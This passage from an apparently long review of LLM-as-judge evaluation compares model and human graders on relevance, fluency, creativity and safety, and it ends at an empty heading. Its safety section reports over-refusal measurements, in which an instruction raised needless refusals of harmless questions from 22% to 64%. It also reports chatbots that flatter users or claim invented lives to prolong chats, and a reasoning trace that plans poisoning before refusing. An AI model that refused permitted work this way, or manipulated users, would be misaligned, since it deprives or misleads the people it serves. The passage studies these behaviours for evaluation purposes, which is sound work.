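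Model judges tend to overrate relevance. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that they often do so with high confidence, and that they can be swayed by a passage's length and superficial word matches. This is a problem for the proposal in *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) to let a model decide the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to people. But errors vary with the setup. In *TRUE* (2025), a framework that derives rubrics from examples, the model's labels bunched towards the middle of the scale. Judges can also be influenced by the grades they have just given or by how recent a document appears to be.

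One way to improve a model judge is to give it more detail about what the person wants. A query such as "jaguar speed" could refer to the animal or the car, and a short description of the need makes clear which. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that such descriptions improve model labels. Context also matters when judging chatbots, because a judge that sees only the last message in a conversation may mark down a reply that answers an earlier one.

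Both sides have good evidence because they address different decisions. Model labels are good enough to sort a wide range of systems cheaply, at least when the systems don't contain the judge. Dietz and colleagues point out that a high tau on last year's systems is weak evidence about next year's, since developers increasingly build model judges into their products. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many papers warn of circularity but few have measured it. *DoGMaTiQ* and *TRUE* both take the common precaution of using a judge from another model family, but this does not help if the developer has tuned the system to the judge's prompt.

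The choice of measure also matters. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that model labels reproduced the human ranking on measures that reward putting the best documents first, but not on plain precision and recall among the first ten results.

A model judge is therefore the sensible default for relevance when comparing whole systems, provided the judge sees the full request. People should grade the closest contenders and any system that uses the judge or a related model. Using the judge's score to accept or reject single items requires further evidence, because a good match in rankings does not show that a particular score, such as 4, is the right cutoff. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, argues that any validation applies only to one exact combination of model, prompt, rubric, scale and threshold.

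### Coherence and fluency

A text is coherent if its sentences connect and build on each other, and fluent if each sentence is well formed. Any careful reader can grade both from the text alone, but model judges don't handle them equally well, at least on SummEval, a collection of graded news summaries.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, grade all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. Three experts and five crowd workers had already graded each one for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. Relevance here means keeping the important content, and consistency means including nothing the article doesn't support.

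A single summary's grades can differ widely between criteria. One article reported that the pundit Paul Merson had mocked the footballer Andros Townsend for coming on as a substitute with seven minutes left. The summary wrongly named Merson as the substitute and ended with a stray link to football news. The experts' median grades were 1 for coherence, 1 for consistency, 2 for relevance and 3 for fluency.

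The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the experts' median grade and every other source. The first column estimates how well one expert agrees with the rest, by comparing each expert with the median of the other two.

| Criterion | One expert | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
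| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 |

On the 320 summaries set aside for testing, the judges' alphas were much the same, at 0.48 to 0.64 for the first three criteria and −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency.

The judges agreed with the experts nearly as well as an individual expert did on coherence, and slightly better on relevance. The comparison favors the judges a little, because a median of three experts is steadier than a median of two and so easier to match. The experts had also corrected their grades in a second round, which raised their agreement with each other from 0.41 to 0.71 on a related measure.

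The crowd workers did far worse than the model judges on everything except fluency, even though they had agreed with each other better than the experts did in the first round. Their grades for the four criteria rose and fell together, as if they had given each summary one overall mark four times. The experts and the model judges distinguished between the criteria. An evaluator who checked only whether the crowd workers agreed with each other would have missed this problem.

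The judges disagreed with the experts on fluency for a different reason. The experts' median was a perfect 5 for 86% of summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would have matched them 86% of the time. Gemma matched them on 13% and Qwen on 25%, and both usually graded lower. The rubric probably contributed, because it asked for sentences free of formatting and capitalisation errors, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case. A judge that applies the rule literally will mark down almost every summary. The experts had the same definition, but they could see that all the summaries were in lower case and presumably ignored it.

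Haldar and colleagues suggest that the rubric may be the cause, but they did not test this. A simple test would be to restore the capital letters and see whether the grades rise.

The judges still put the summaries in roughly the right order. The rank correlation between their fluency scores and the experts' was 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen, which is weak but positive. Alpha can be negative when the order is right because it also penalises grades that are too high or too low throughout. Suppose experts give nine summaries a 5 and one a 4, and a judge gives the same nine a 4 and the last a 3. The order is perfect, but every grade is one point too low. The average squared difference between the two grades for a summary is 1. Between two grades drawn at random from all twenty, it is only about 0.72, because most of them are 4s and 5s. So

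$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{0.72} \approx -0.4$$

which is close to Gemma's result. Adding one point to each of this judge's grades would raise alpha to 1. Real judges need a less tidy correction, but a small set of expert grades can show whether the trouble lies in the order or in the scale.

Some evidence suggests that the models' internal activity contained more information about fluency than their grades did. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it gave a grade, and trained a simple statistical model to predict the experts' grades from it. The predictions agreed with the experts at an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60 on fluency. Part of the improvement came from training on expert grades, but predicting those grades from the judges' own scores helped less. This diagnosis needs an open model, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' internal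 activity.

SummEval is a limited guide to current systems because its summaries come from systems older than today's chatbots and contain more surface errors. Modern text is nearly always grammatical, so most fluency grades would now be at the top of the scale, and small differences in how a judge reads the rubric would matter even more.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also tested coherence, using newer models. Five models explained in one sentence what a speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all the explanations on five criteria, and trained human graders rated 60 of them. When the researchers averaged the grades for each model, the judge's coherence score followed the human ratings more closely than its scores for correctness or faithfulness to the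 context did.

That result comes from only five models with 12 human-rated explanations each. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped in the middle of a sentence, which a judge can notice without a fine sense of coherence. The judge's scores also differed considerably in size from the human scores, and the judge had trouble with explanations that went beyond a speaker's literal words. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to weed out poor models, but advise against replacing human graders with them.

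For coherence, a capable model judge is a better default than untrained crowd graders, provided that people check a sample of its grades. It should grade each criterion in a separate prompt so that a fault in one doesn't affect the grades for the others. The same applies to fluency, but the rubric should also say whether lower case, bullet points or dialect count as errors. Otherwise, a judge and an expert can both follow the rubric and still give opposite grades.

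### Style and creativity

A model judge or even a simple program can apply a company's style guide, but only readers can say whether they like how a reply sounds. Creativity also depends on the reader, since a plot twist that surprises one person may be familiar to another who has read different books.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared human and model graders on 200 short stories. Half came from an internet forum where people write stories from prompts, and half from five AI models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. A group of 115 volunteers, from professors to people outside universities, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. Llama 3.3 70B graded the stories on the same qualities, using a separate prompt for each.

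The judge's grades were poor predictors of the readers' grades. For the human-written stories, the highest rank correlation on any quality was 0.31, for elaboration (richness of detail). The correlation was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The researchers couldn't calculate a correlation for most qualities of the AI stories, because the judge gave almost all of those stories the top grade.

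| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities, and each difference was statistically significant. The readers' scores differed significantly only on elaboration and authenticity. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge has a strong bias towards AI stories.

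The averages make the evidence of bias less clear-cut. Readers also favoured the AI stories on every quality except surprise. On creativity, they rated the AI stories 0.11 points higher, and the judge rated them 0.10 higher. The judge's difference was statistically significant because its grades hardly varied, and it could not have been much larger because the human stories already averaged 4.90. The evidence of bias is stronger on novelty, where the judge favoured the AI stories by 0.70 points and readers by 0.15, and on surprise, where the judge favoured the AI stories and readers favoured the human ones.

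The study has other weaknesses. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the averages are noisy, which pushes any correlation with them towards zero. The human and AI stories came from different prompts. Most readers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, so some readers may have been rating a human plot in prose written by a model. The judge was also well behind the best models of 2026. Its instructions may also have raised its grades, because a 5 required only clear and strong evidence of the quality, not exceptional work. None of this explains why a judge would rate nearly every AI story perfect, but a stronger judge with a stricter rubric might do better.

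#### What pulls a judge's grades

The story study's most useful finding may be that the readers' creativity grades tracked different qualities from the judge's. The readers' grades correlated with novelty, originality, surprise and value. The judge's correlated most closely with elaboration and not at all with surprise. Detail is easy to identify in a text, and longer texts have more room for it. A developer who trained a model against this judge would probably get stories that were more descriptive but not more surprising.

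Length, formatting and family style are the best-known influences of this kind. A longer answer can look more thorough, and headings and bullet points can make it look better organised, so the judge may reward signs of quality that are easy to produce. The surface predictors of the MT-Bench votes suggest that people are influenced in the same way, so a judge's preference for long answers is a bias only to the extent that it is stronger than the readers' own.

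An evaluator can estimate this from pairs of answers that several readers have compared. Let $P$ be the probability that the judge prefers the first answer, $r$ the readers' lean towards it and $\ell$ how much longer it is than the second. Then fit

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,r + c\,\ell$$

If $c$ is clearly above zero, the judge rewards length more than the readers do. If $a$ is above zero, the judge favours whichever answer comes first. To test for formatting bias, the evaluator can replace $\ell$ with the difference in the number of headings or bullet points. Each pair needs several readers, because if $r$ is noisy, $c$ will also include some of the readers' own preference for length.

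It is less clear whether judges favour the style of their own model family. Earlier research found that models favour their own writing, and Tutone and colleagues describe their result as self-preference. But Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories in their study and still favoured those by five models from other companies, which suggests a general preference for machine-written prose. If so, the usual precaution of choosing a judge from another family will not fully protect an evaluation that compares people's writing with a model's. It may still help when all the candidates are models, since a general preference for machine-written prose would benefit them all.

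A good example of the desired text can make a judge more accurate. *RAVEL* (2026) tested judges on 200 writing tasks by checking whether they preferred the same outputs as trained human graders. The researchers removed parts of the judge's instructions in turn and found that a high-quality reference text mattered most. It improved the judge's performance by 36% on tasks that asked for a whole text from scratch. A reference makes sense when a task has a recognised way to do it well, as with a formal letter or an edit. For creative work it could backfire, because the judge may mark a story down for differing from the reference.

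#### Predicting a preference and establishing it

A model can predict which of two answers readers will like, and may do so well if it has seen many similar choices, but the readers determine whether it is right. If a judge grades a joke as funny and the intended audience doesn't laugh, the judge is wrong, however good its reasons. The painkiller dose is different because a judge with the leaflet can be right even when every reader is wrong. Someone has to ask readers which answers they like to find out how accurate the predictions are.

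Preferences can also change. Readers who enjoyed a chatbot's cheerful openings in the first week may be tired of them by the tenth, but a judge trained on the first week's votes will keep rewarding them. The same problem arises with a new audience. A statistical test can check whether a judge predicts a particular group's grades well enough to stand in for one of its members, but the test needs fresh human grades.

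Readers from the intended audience should therefore be the default graders for style and creativity, with several for each item. Before they start, a model judge can remove outputs that break the style guide or ignore the prompt. It can also sort many drafts if the evaluator has checked its ratings against those of the same kind of reader. But it should not choose the winner by itself, particularly if a person wrote one of the candidates.

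### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which projects are worth doing. A judgement of taste can be wrong, even though it looks like a matter of style, because a project can turn out to be useful or useless. But the outcome may take years to appear, and no one learns what the rejected projects would have produced, so evaluators have to use experts' opinions in the meantime.

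An evaluator could test a model judge by showing it pairs of research proposals and counting how often it picks the one that experts prefer. Guessing would be right half the time, so the test needs many pairs. If the judge matched the experts on 58 of 100 pairs, its true rate could be from about 48% to 67%, so it might be no better than guessing.

The experts' choices are also an imperfect standard, so the same test should measure how often one expert picks the proposal the others prefer. That rate shows how well we can reasonably expect a judge to do.

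For now, experts should judge which proposed projects are more promising, preferably several of them working separately. A model judge can check a proposal for errors or for overlap with earlier work, because those questions have answers that can be found. Its ratings of how promising a project is should not count until it has done well on a test of that judgment.

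## Harmful content and refusals

Safety covers several criteria, and model judges don't grade them equally well. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that answer spoken questions on pairs of questions that sound alike, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. A good chatbot refuses to help with the fake and explains how to get the official one. But a reply that contains a refusal can still be harmful if the chatbot goes on to explain how to make the fake, rather than, say, why forgery is a crime.

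A chatbot that refuses every request passes a test for harmful content but is useless. An evaluator therefore has to check separately whether a reply helps someone do harm, whether it refuses, and whether the question warranted a refusal.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a grade can also depend on whether the judge reads both parts. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had judges grade the reasoning and the answers of 15 models. In one case, the reasoning went through ways to poison someone, but the final answer was a polite refusal. A judge that reads only the answer would pass this response. Whether the unsafe reasoning counts as a failure depends on who can see it. Average severity was higher in the reasoning than in the answers for all 15 models, but the largest gap was only 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 5, because most of the material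 was harmless.

### Counting refusals

The cheapest way to grade refusals is a program that looks for stock phrases. Lin and colleagues' list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "avoid", "It's important to note" and "Hello!", so a helpful reply about how to avoid bank charges would count as a refusal.

By this count, the audio model Qwen2-Audio refused 62% of the harmful questions and 22% of their harmless counterparts. When the researchers added an instruction to watch for harmful requests, it refused 90% of the harmful questions, but also 64% of the harmless ones. On a general benchmark of everyday audio questions, the same instruction raised refusals only from about 1% to 3%. An evaluator who used only that benchmark would have concluded that the instruction caused almost no needless refusals, so a sample meant to measure them has to include harmless questions that look dangerous.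 The phrase list may exaggerate all these rates, but it can't easily explain a jump from 22% to 64%.

A model judge can assess the whole reply instead of searching for particular phrases. Where refusals are common, judges agree on whether a reply is a refusal more than they agree on almost any other safety question.

### Six judges, six criteria and six languages

In May 2026, researchers from Canada's National Research Council and IMDA, a Singapore government agency, compared judges across safety criteria in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They used 300 questions requesting advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as an estimate of someone's credit score or a verdict on a job applicant, and 56 about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o-mini answered all of them, and the researchers used Google Translate to put the questions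 and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Command-A, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge gave every reply a yes or no on six criteria: whether it was safe, was helpful, refused, gave warnings, explained its decision, and took account of cultural cues in the question. The table shows how well the judges agreed on the English replies.

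| Criterion | Regulated advice: alpha | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Violence: alpha | Violence: raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.04 | 74% | 0.60 | 92% |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 95% |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 | 90% |
| Warnings | 0.13 | 82% | 0.52 | 81% |
| Explanation | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 | 77% |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 | 85% | 0.03 | 54% |

On violence, the judges agreed closely about refusals and fairly well about safety. On regulated advice, their agreement about safety was no better than chance. Their raw agreement was 74%, and shuffling their verdicts at random would have produced about 75%.

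Unlike the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 73% of the English questions safe but most of the answers unsafe, because it applied the rule that a language model should not give such advice at all. This disagreement is about policy, so a prompt stating whether a chatbot may estimate a credit score would probably remove much of it. A better model with the same prompt might not.

On helpfulness, raw agreement was 90% for both regulated advice and violence questions, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.19 for regulated advice and 0.78 for violence. Chance agreement would have been about 88% on regulated advice, because nearly every verdict was the same, and about 55% on violence.

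An even more extreme case comes from a comparison of each judge with itself. The researchers checked whether a judge gave the same verdict on a reply in all six languages. On whether replies to the regulated questions were refusals, Command-A's verdicts matched in 99.89% of pairs, yet its alpha was 0.00. A single stray "yes" would produce exactly these figures. With 300 replies in six languages there are 1,800 verdicts, and each reply's six verdicts form 15 pairs, or 4,500 in all. One "yes" among the "no" verdicts creates five mismatched pairs. If someone shuffled all the verdicts, the chance that a random pair included that "yes" would be 2 in 1,800. So

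$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{5/4500}{2/1800} = 0$$

The sample contained almost no refusals, so neither the 99.89% nor the zero measures how well Command-A recognises them. GPT-4o-mini refused many of the violence questions, so those questions do test this, and Command-A's alpha across languages on them was 0.91.

The judges' safety verdicts were less consistent. Across languages, individual judges' alphas ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 on violence. On regulated advice, they ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for five of the judges, while GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time, so its alpha is undefined. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each regulated-advice answer in ten ways, for example more formally or with the verdict first. Across those rewrites, the alphas for safety ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Some of that instability reflects real changes in the answers, because some rewrites made the recommendation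 more enthusiastic or more hedged, and a hedged answer about a loan may be safer.

The researchers read a sample of Gemini's verdicts in English and Hindi and noticed that it was better at spotting what a reply contained than what it left out. Gemini often failed to object when a reply gave only a credit score, with no disclaimer. In one case it marked the Hindi version unsafe because it lacked warnings but marked the English version safe, although that lacked them too. In other cases it mentioned a safety problem under helpfulness or warnings but still marked the reply safe.

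Without human labels, the study can show that judges disagree but not which of them is right. Comparing the two groups of questions also partly means comparing two kinds of reply, because GPT-4o-mini mostly answered the violent questions with refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easy to recognise. High agreement on those replies is weak evidence of how the judges would grade a long, half-compliant answer about weapons.

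### Judges that agree with people

Other studies from 2026 found that model judges agreed with human graders nearly as well as the graders agreed with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for instance by flattering users or claiming human experiences. Six people checked the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on 90 replies, with two people for each reply. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the people, compared with 0.76 among the people themselves.

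That average hides large differences between criteria. In a second check, the researchers again had two people grade each reply, this time with 20 replies for each of nine kinds of violation. The table gives kappas for five of the nine.

| Violation | Between people | Claude Opus 4.6 and people | GPT-5.4 and people | Gemini 3.1 Pro and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal life | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
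| Expressed emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Tactics to prolong the chat | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Deference to false claims | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| All nine together | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

A claim to have a sister or a favourite restaurant is easy to find. Flattery is harder, because the grader has to decide whether the user's work deserved the praise. People still agreed well about it, so the lack of a human standard doesn't explain the judges' low scores. Twenty replies per row is a small sample, but all three judges scored low on flattery, so chance is a less likely explanation.

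GPT-5.4 and Claude ranked the 26 chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96, even though GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed much less closely with people's than Claude's did. The chatbots' violation rates ranged from 14% to 67%, so most were easy to tell apart. As with search systems, a judge can be good enough to rank chatbots that differ this widely and still be unreliable on individual replies.

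Li and colleagues report even better agreement. Their two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, graded material from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, such as physical harm, privacy and medical misinformation. A 4 or 5 counted as unsafe. Three people graded 80 samples the same way.

| Text graded | Between people | Judges and people | Between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
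| Final answers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The kappas come from 1,600 grades, but only 80 texts, and grades for the same text are not independent. Pooling the principles also makes agreement easier, because the total includes obvious grades, such as that a reply about street drugs does not violate copyright. The researchers also balanced the sample across kinds of failure, so it contained far more unsafe material than their full collection, and kappa tends to be higher on such a sample. The people graded the same material, so none of this puts the judges at a disadvantage against them, but the figures don't establish that the judges match people on each of the 20 principles.

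Both studies gave recent general-purpose models the same detailed rubric that the human graders used. Model judges are most likely to do well on safety under these conditions.

### Judges that do little better than chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It concerns adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to get harmful text out of a model and a judge decides whether they succeeded. People labelled 6,642 replies from four open models, from a small Gemma model to Qwen3 32B. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four open judges built to detect harmful content: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard 3 and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark.

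On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't help. JailJudge gave a harmful reply from Llama a higher score than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the test method, and guessing would again give 50%.

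These results are less general than the title suggests. The judges are older, mostly small models, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a current frontier model with a detailed rubric would do. The bigger limitation is that people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge would get right, and kept the replies judges are most likely to get wrong. If 9,000 of 10,000 replies were plain refusals, and the judges were right about all of those but only 57% of the other 1,000, their overall accuracy would still be almost 96%.

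The filter also hides the errors that matter most for safety, which are harmful replies that StrongREJECT passed as harmless. No person saw those replies, so the data can't show how many there were. The researchers chose this design because labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget. But evaluators can't measure a judge's sensitivity on a safety-critical criterion if people label only the replies it flags.

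Even so, the figures cast doubt on the way evaluators often use such judges. Of the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT flagged, people found only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Most of the successes in a rate based on those flags would be false alarms. The usual scoring rule makes this worse, because it counts a test as a success if the judge flags any one of many replies. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and 100 harmless replies, the chance of at least one flag is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies before concluding that the model failed, and correcting the reported rate for the judge's errors.

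Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. The human graders counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its information was wrong and would not have worked, or if it gave partial help with many caveats. A judge trained to another definition could apply it correctly and still score lower here.

A smaller study isolates one cause of error, the style of the reply. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which replies were harmful. The table shows the share of harmful replies that four open judges missed.

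| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Of the 50 harmful replies, HarmBench missed 12 more in story form and WildGuard only five more. The three judges that missed more harm in stories also raised fewer false alarms, so the narrative style seems to have made them more lenient in general. LLaMA Guard's false alarm rate instead rose from 12% to 18%.

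An evaluator who checks a judge on short factual answers and then uses it on a storytelling app could be wrong about how often it catches harmful replies there. The evaluator can easily repeat the test with a newer judge by taking known harmful replies, rewriting them in the product's styles, having a person confirm that they are still harmful, and counting how many the judge misses.

### Missed harms and false alarms

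High agreement with people doesn't show which way a judge errs. Lin and colleagues had people label 500 replies as safe or unsafe without knowing which model had written them or what the judge had decided. The judge agreed with their labels on 90.8% of the replies (kappa 0.81). It missed only three unsafe replies but flagged 43 safe ones as unsafe.

In all 43 false alarms, the chatbot declined to help and then said something harmless on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous or what legal options existed. The judge apparently reacted to the topic. Training a chatbot against this judge would teach it to give curt refusals with no explanation.

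In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) found that a model judge missed unsafe replies more often than it flagged safe ones. They sent adversarial requests in English and Hausa, a West African language, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Two experts labelled 270 of the replies. Of these, the judge missed 26 unsafe replies and flagged 10 safe ones. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but both are shares of all 270 replies, so the judge missed more than 9.6% of the unsafe ones.

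The paper reports that 94.4% of the replies the judge flagged were unsafe, which lets us estimate how many replies were safe and unsafe overall. If the other 5.6% are the 10 false alarms, the judge flagged about 179 replies and was right about 169 of them. Adding the 26 unsafe replies it missed gives about 195 unsafe replies, which leaves about 75 safe ones.

| | Lin and colleagues | Said and Sani |
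|---|---|---|
| Replies checked | 500 | 270 |
| Unsafe, according to people | 186 (37%) | about 195 (72%) |
| Unsafe, according to the judge | 226 (45%) | about 179 (66%) |
| Missed harms, as a share of unsafe replies | 3 (1.6%) | 26 (13%) |
| False alarms, as a share of safe replies | 43 (14%) | 10 (13%) |

Said and Sani's judge therefore made both kinds of error at about the same rate, with more misses because more of the replies were unsafe. Its kappa with the experts works out at about 0.69, as high as the experts' kappa with each other, but it let through roughly one harmful reply in eight. Its reported confidence averaged 0.99, so it would have been little help in finding the errors.

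Lin and colleagues treat their reported rates of harm as upper bounds, and Said and Sani treat theirs as lower bounds. Both are right on balance for the samples they checked, but neither rule holds for every share of unsafe replies. If only 2% of replies were unsafe, as might happen in ordinary use, either judge would flag about 15% of replies, roughly seven times the true share. Lin and colleagues' judge would still be much better for screening, because it would miss about one unsafe reply in 60. That estimate is based on three misses, though, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 5%.

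Replies that begin with a refusal seem hard to judge, whether they are harmful or harmless. Said and Sani describe unsafe replies in their data that refused and then helped anyway, and others that withheld key details but gave enough to be useful. A judge that relies on the opening refusal will miss these, while one that relies on the topic will flag the harmless explanations that Lin and colleagues found. Test cases for a safety judge should include both harmful and harmless replies of this kind, and the rubric should require the judge to grade what the reply gives the user after the refusal.

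Said and Sani also suspected their Gemini judge of favouring Gemini models, so they had GPT-4o regrade 150 replies. Both judges rated 40% of Claude's replies safe, but the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe and GPT-4o rated 18% safe. If the 150 replies were divided equally among the three chatbots, that difference is four replies. This is a reason to use a judge from another family, but weak evidence of how large the favouritism is.

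### The wording of the policy

A safety judge applies a written policy, and its verdicts should change when the policy's meaning changes and stay the same otherwise. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tests both, using records of what AI agents did on a task. The researchers rewrote one policy without changing its meaning by altering the sentence structure, substituting synonyms, or moving the exceptions from the rules they qualify to a section at the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and level of tolerated risk. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations".

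The table's two columns of extra changes leave out those that also occur on identical reruns.

| Judge | Verdicts that change on an identical rerun | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
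| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The judges do respond to the policy's content. When the policy became more lenient, almost every verdict that changed went from unsafe to safe. But three of the four smaller judges also reacted to rewrites that should have made no difference, and for Claude and DeepSeek, moving the exceptions had the largest effect of these. One judge called a record unsafe on every run, then called it safe when the exceptions came first, although none of them applied. Changing the policy from strict to lenient changed several times as many verdicts as the meaningless rewrites did, so the paper's own figures don't support its description of the two effects as comparably strong.

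GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the test, changed just as many verdicts when the prompt stayed the same as when it was reworded. The paper still rates it "fragile", largely because 31% of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites of clear cases. That figure probably reflects random variation more than sensitivity to wording. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict should reduce that variation.

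A judge that is steady under one policy may not be under another. When the researchers repeated the test with a differently structured policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to the most. Irrelevant details, such as a version number or a note from a review committee, also changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. An evaluator should therefore test the exact text the judge will use, and retest after any edit, even one that only tidies the layout.

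Although the strict and lenient policies covered the same risks, switching between them reversed anywhere from about a third to more than two-thirds of the verdicts. A report that a system is "95% safe" therefore means little unless it states which policy was used.

### Other languages

A judge that works in English may work less well in other languages, and raw agreement can hide the difference. In the Canadian and Singaporean study, the six judges' raw agreement about the safety of replies to violent questions was close to 90% or above in every language. Alpha was 0.60 in English, 0.61 in French and 0.60 in Arabic, but 0.56 in Farsi, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. For regulated advice, alpha was about zero in all six languages, though the French and Farsi rows are identical in every column, probably because of a copying error. Since the replies were machine translations, the judges'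 ratings may partly reflect translation errors.

Two studies that compared model judges with human graders in South Asian languages found better results. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), native speakers used the same policy and scoring guidelines as the judge. Their kappa with the judge on safe versus unsafe was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, and it was lower when the graders used a finer scale. *IndicSafe* (2026) had 18 bilingual graders label 3,000 replies as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, and GPT-4o's kappa with them averaged 0.63 across languages.

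GPT-4o had four labels to choose from, so its lower figure doesn't show that it is the worse judge. *IndicSafe* attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe". But giving partial credit for near misses raised the overall kappa only from 0.64 to 0.67, so these cases seem to explain a small part of the gap.

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union compared a model judge with human graders. They found the judge promising as a baseline but concluded that people were still necessary, especially for subtle harms and replies with mixed signals. They also stressed the need for varied graders who review one another's work.

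A later joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), applied those lessons to AI agents that might leak sensitive information or assist fraud. The participants translated English test data into eight languages and had native speakers check it. They used two judges instead of one and checked both against human labels. They also translated the judges' instructions into the language of the task to see how this affected the judges' reasoning. Translating a policy also rewords it, and the tests of equivalent policy wording used only English, so this was a sensible precaution.

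An evaluator with users in several languages needs native speakers to check the judge in each language, rather than relying on an average over all of them. Each check needs enough unsafe replies to estimate the judge's sensitivity in that language. Translating everything into English first would be cheaper, but the translation may soften a threat or lose the slang that conveys it.

### Panels of judges

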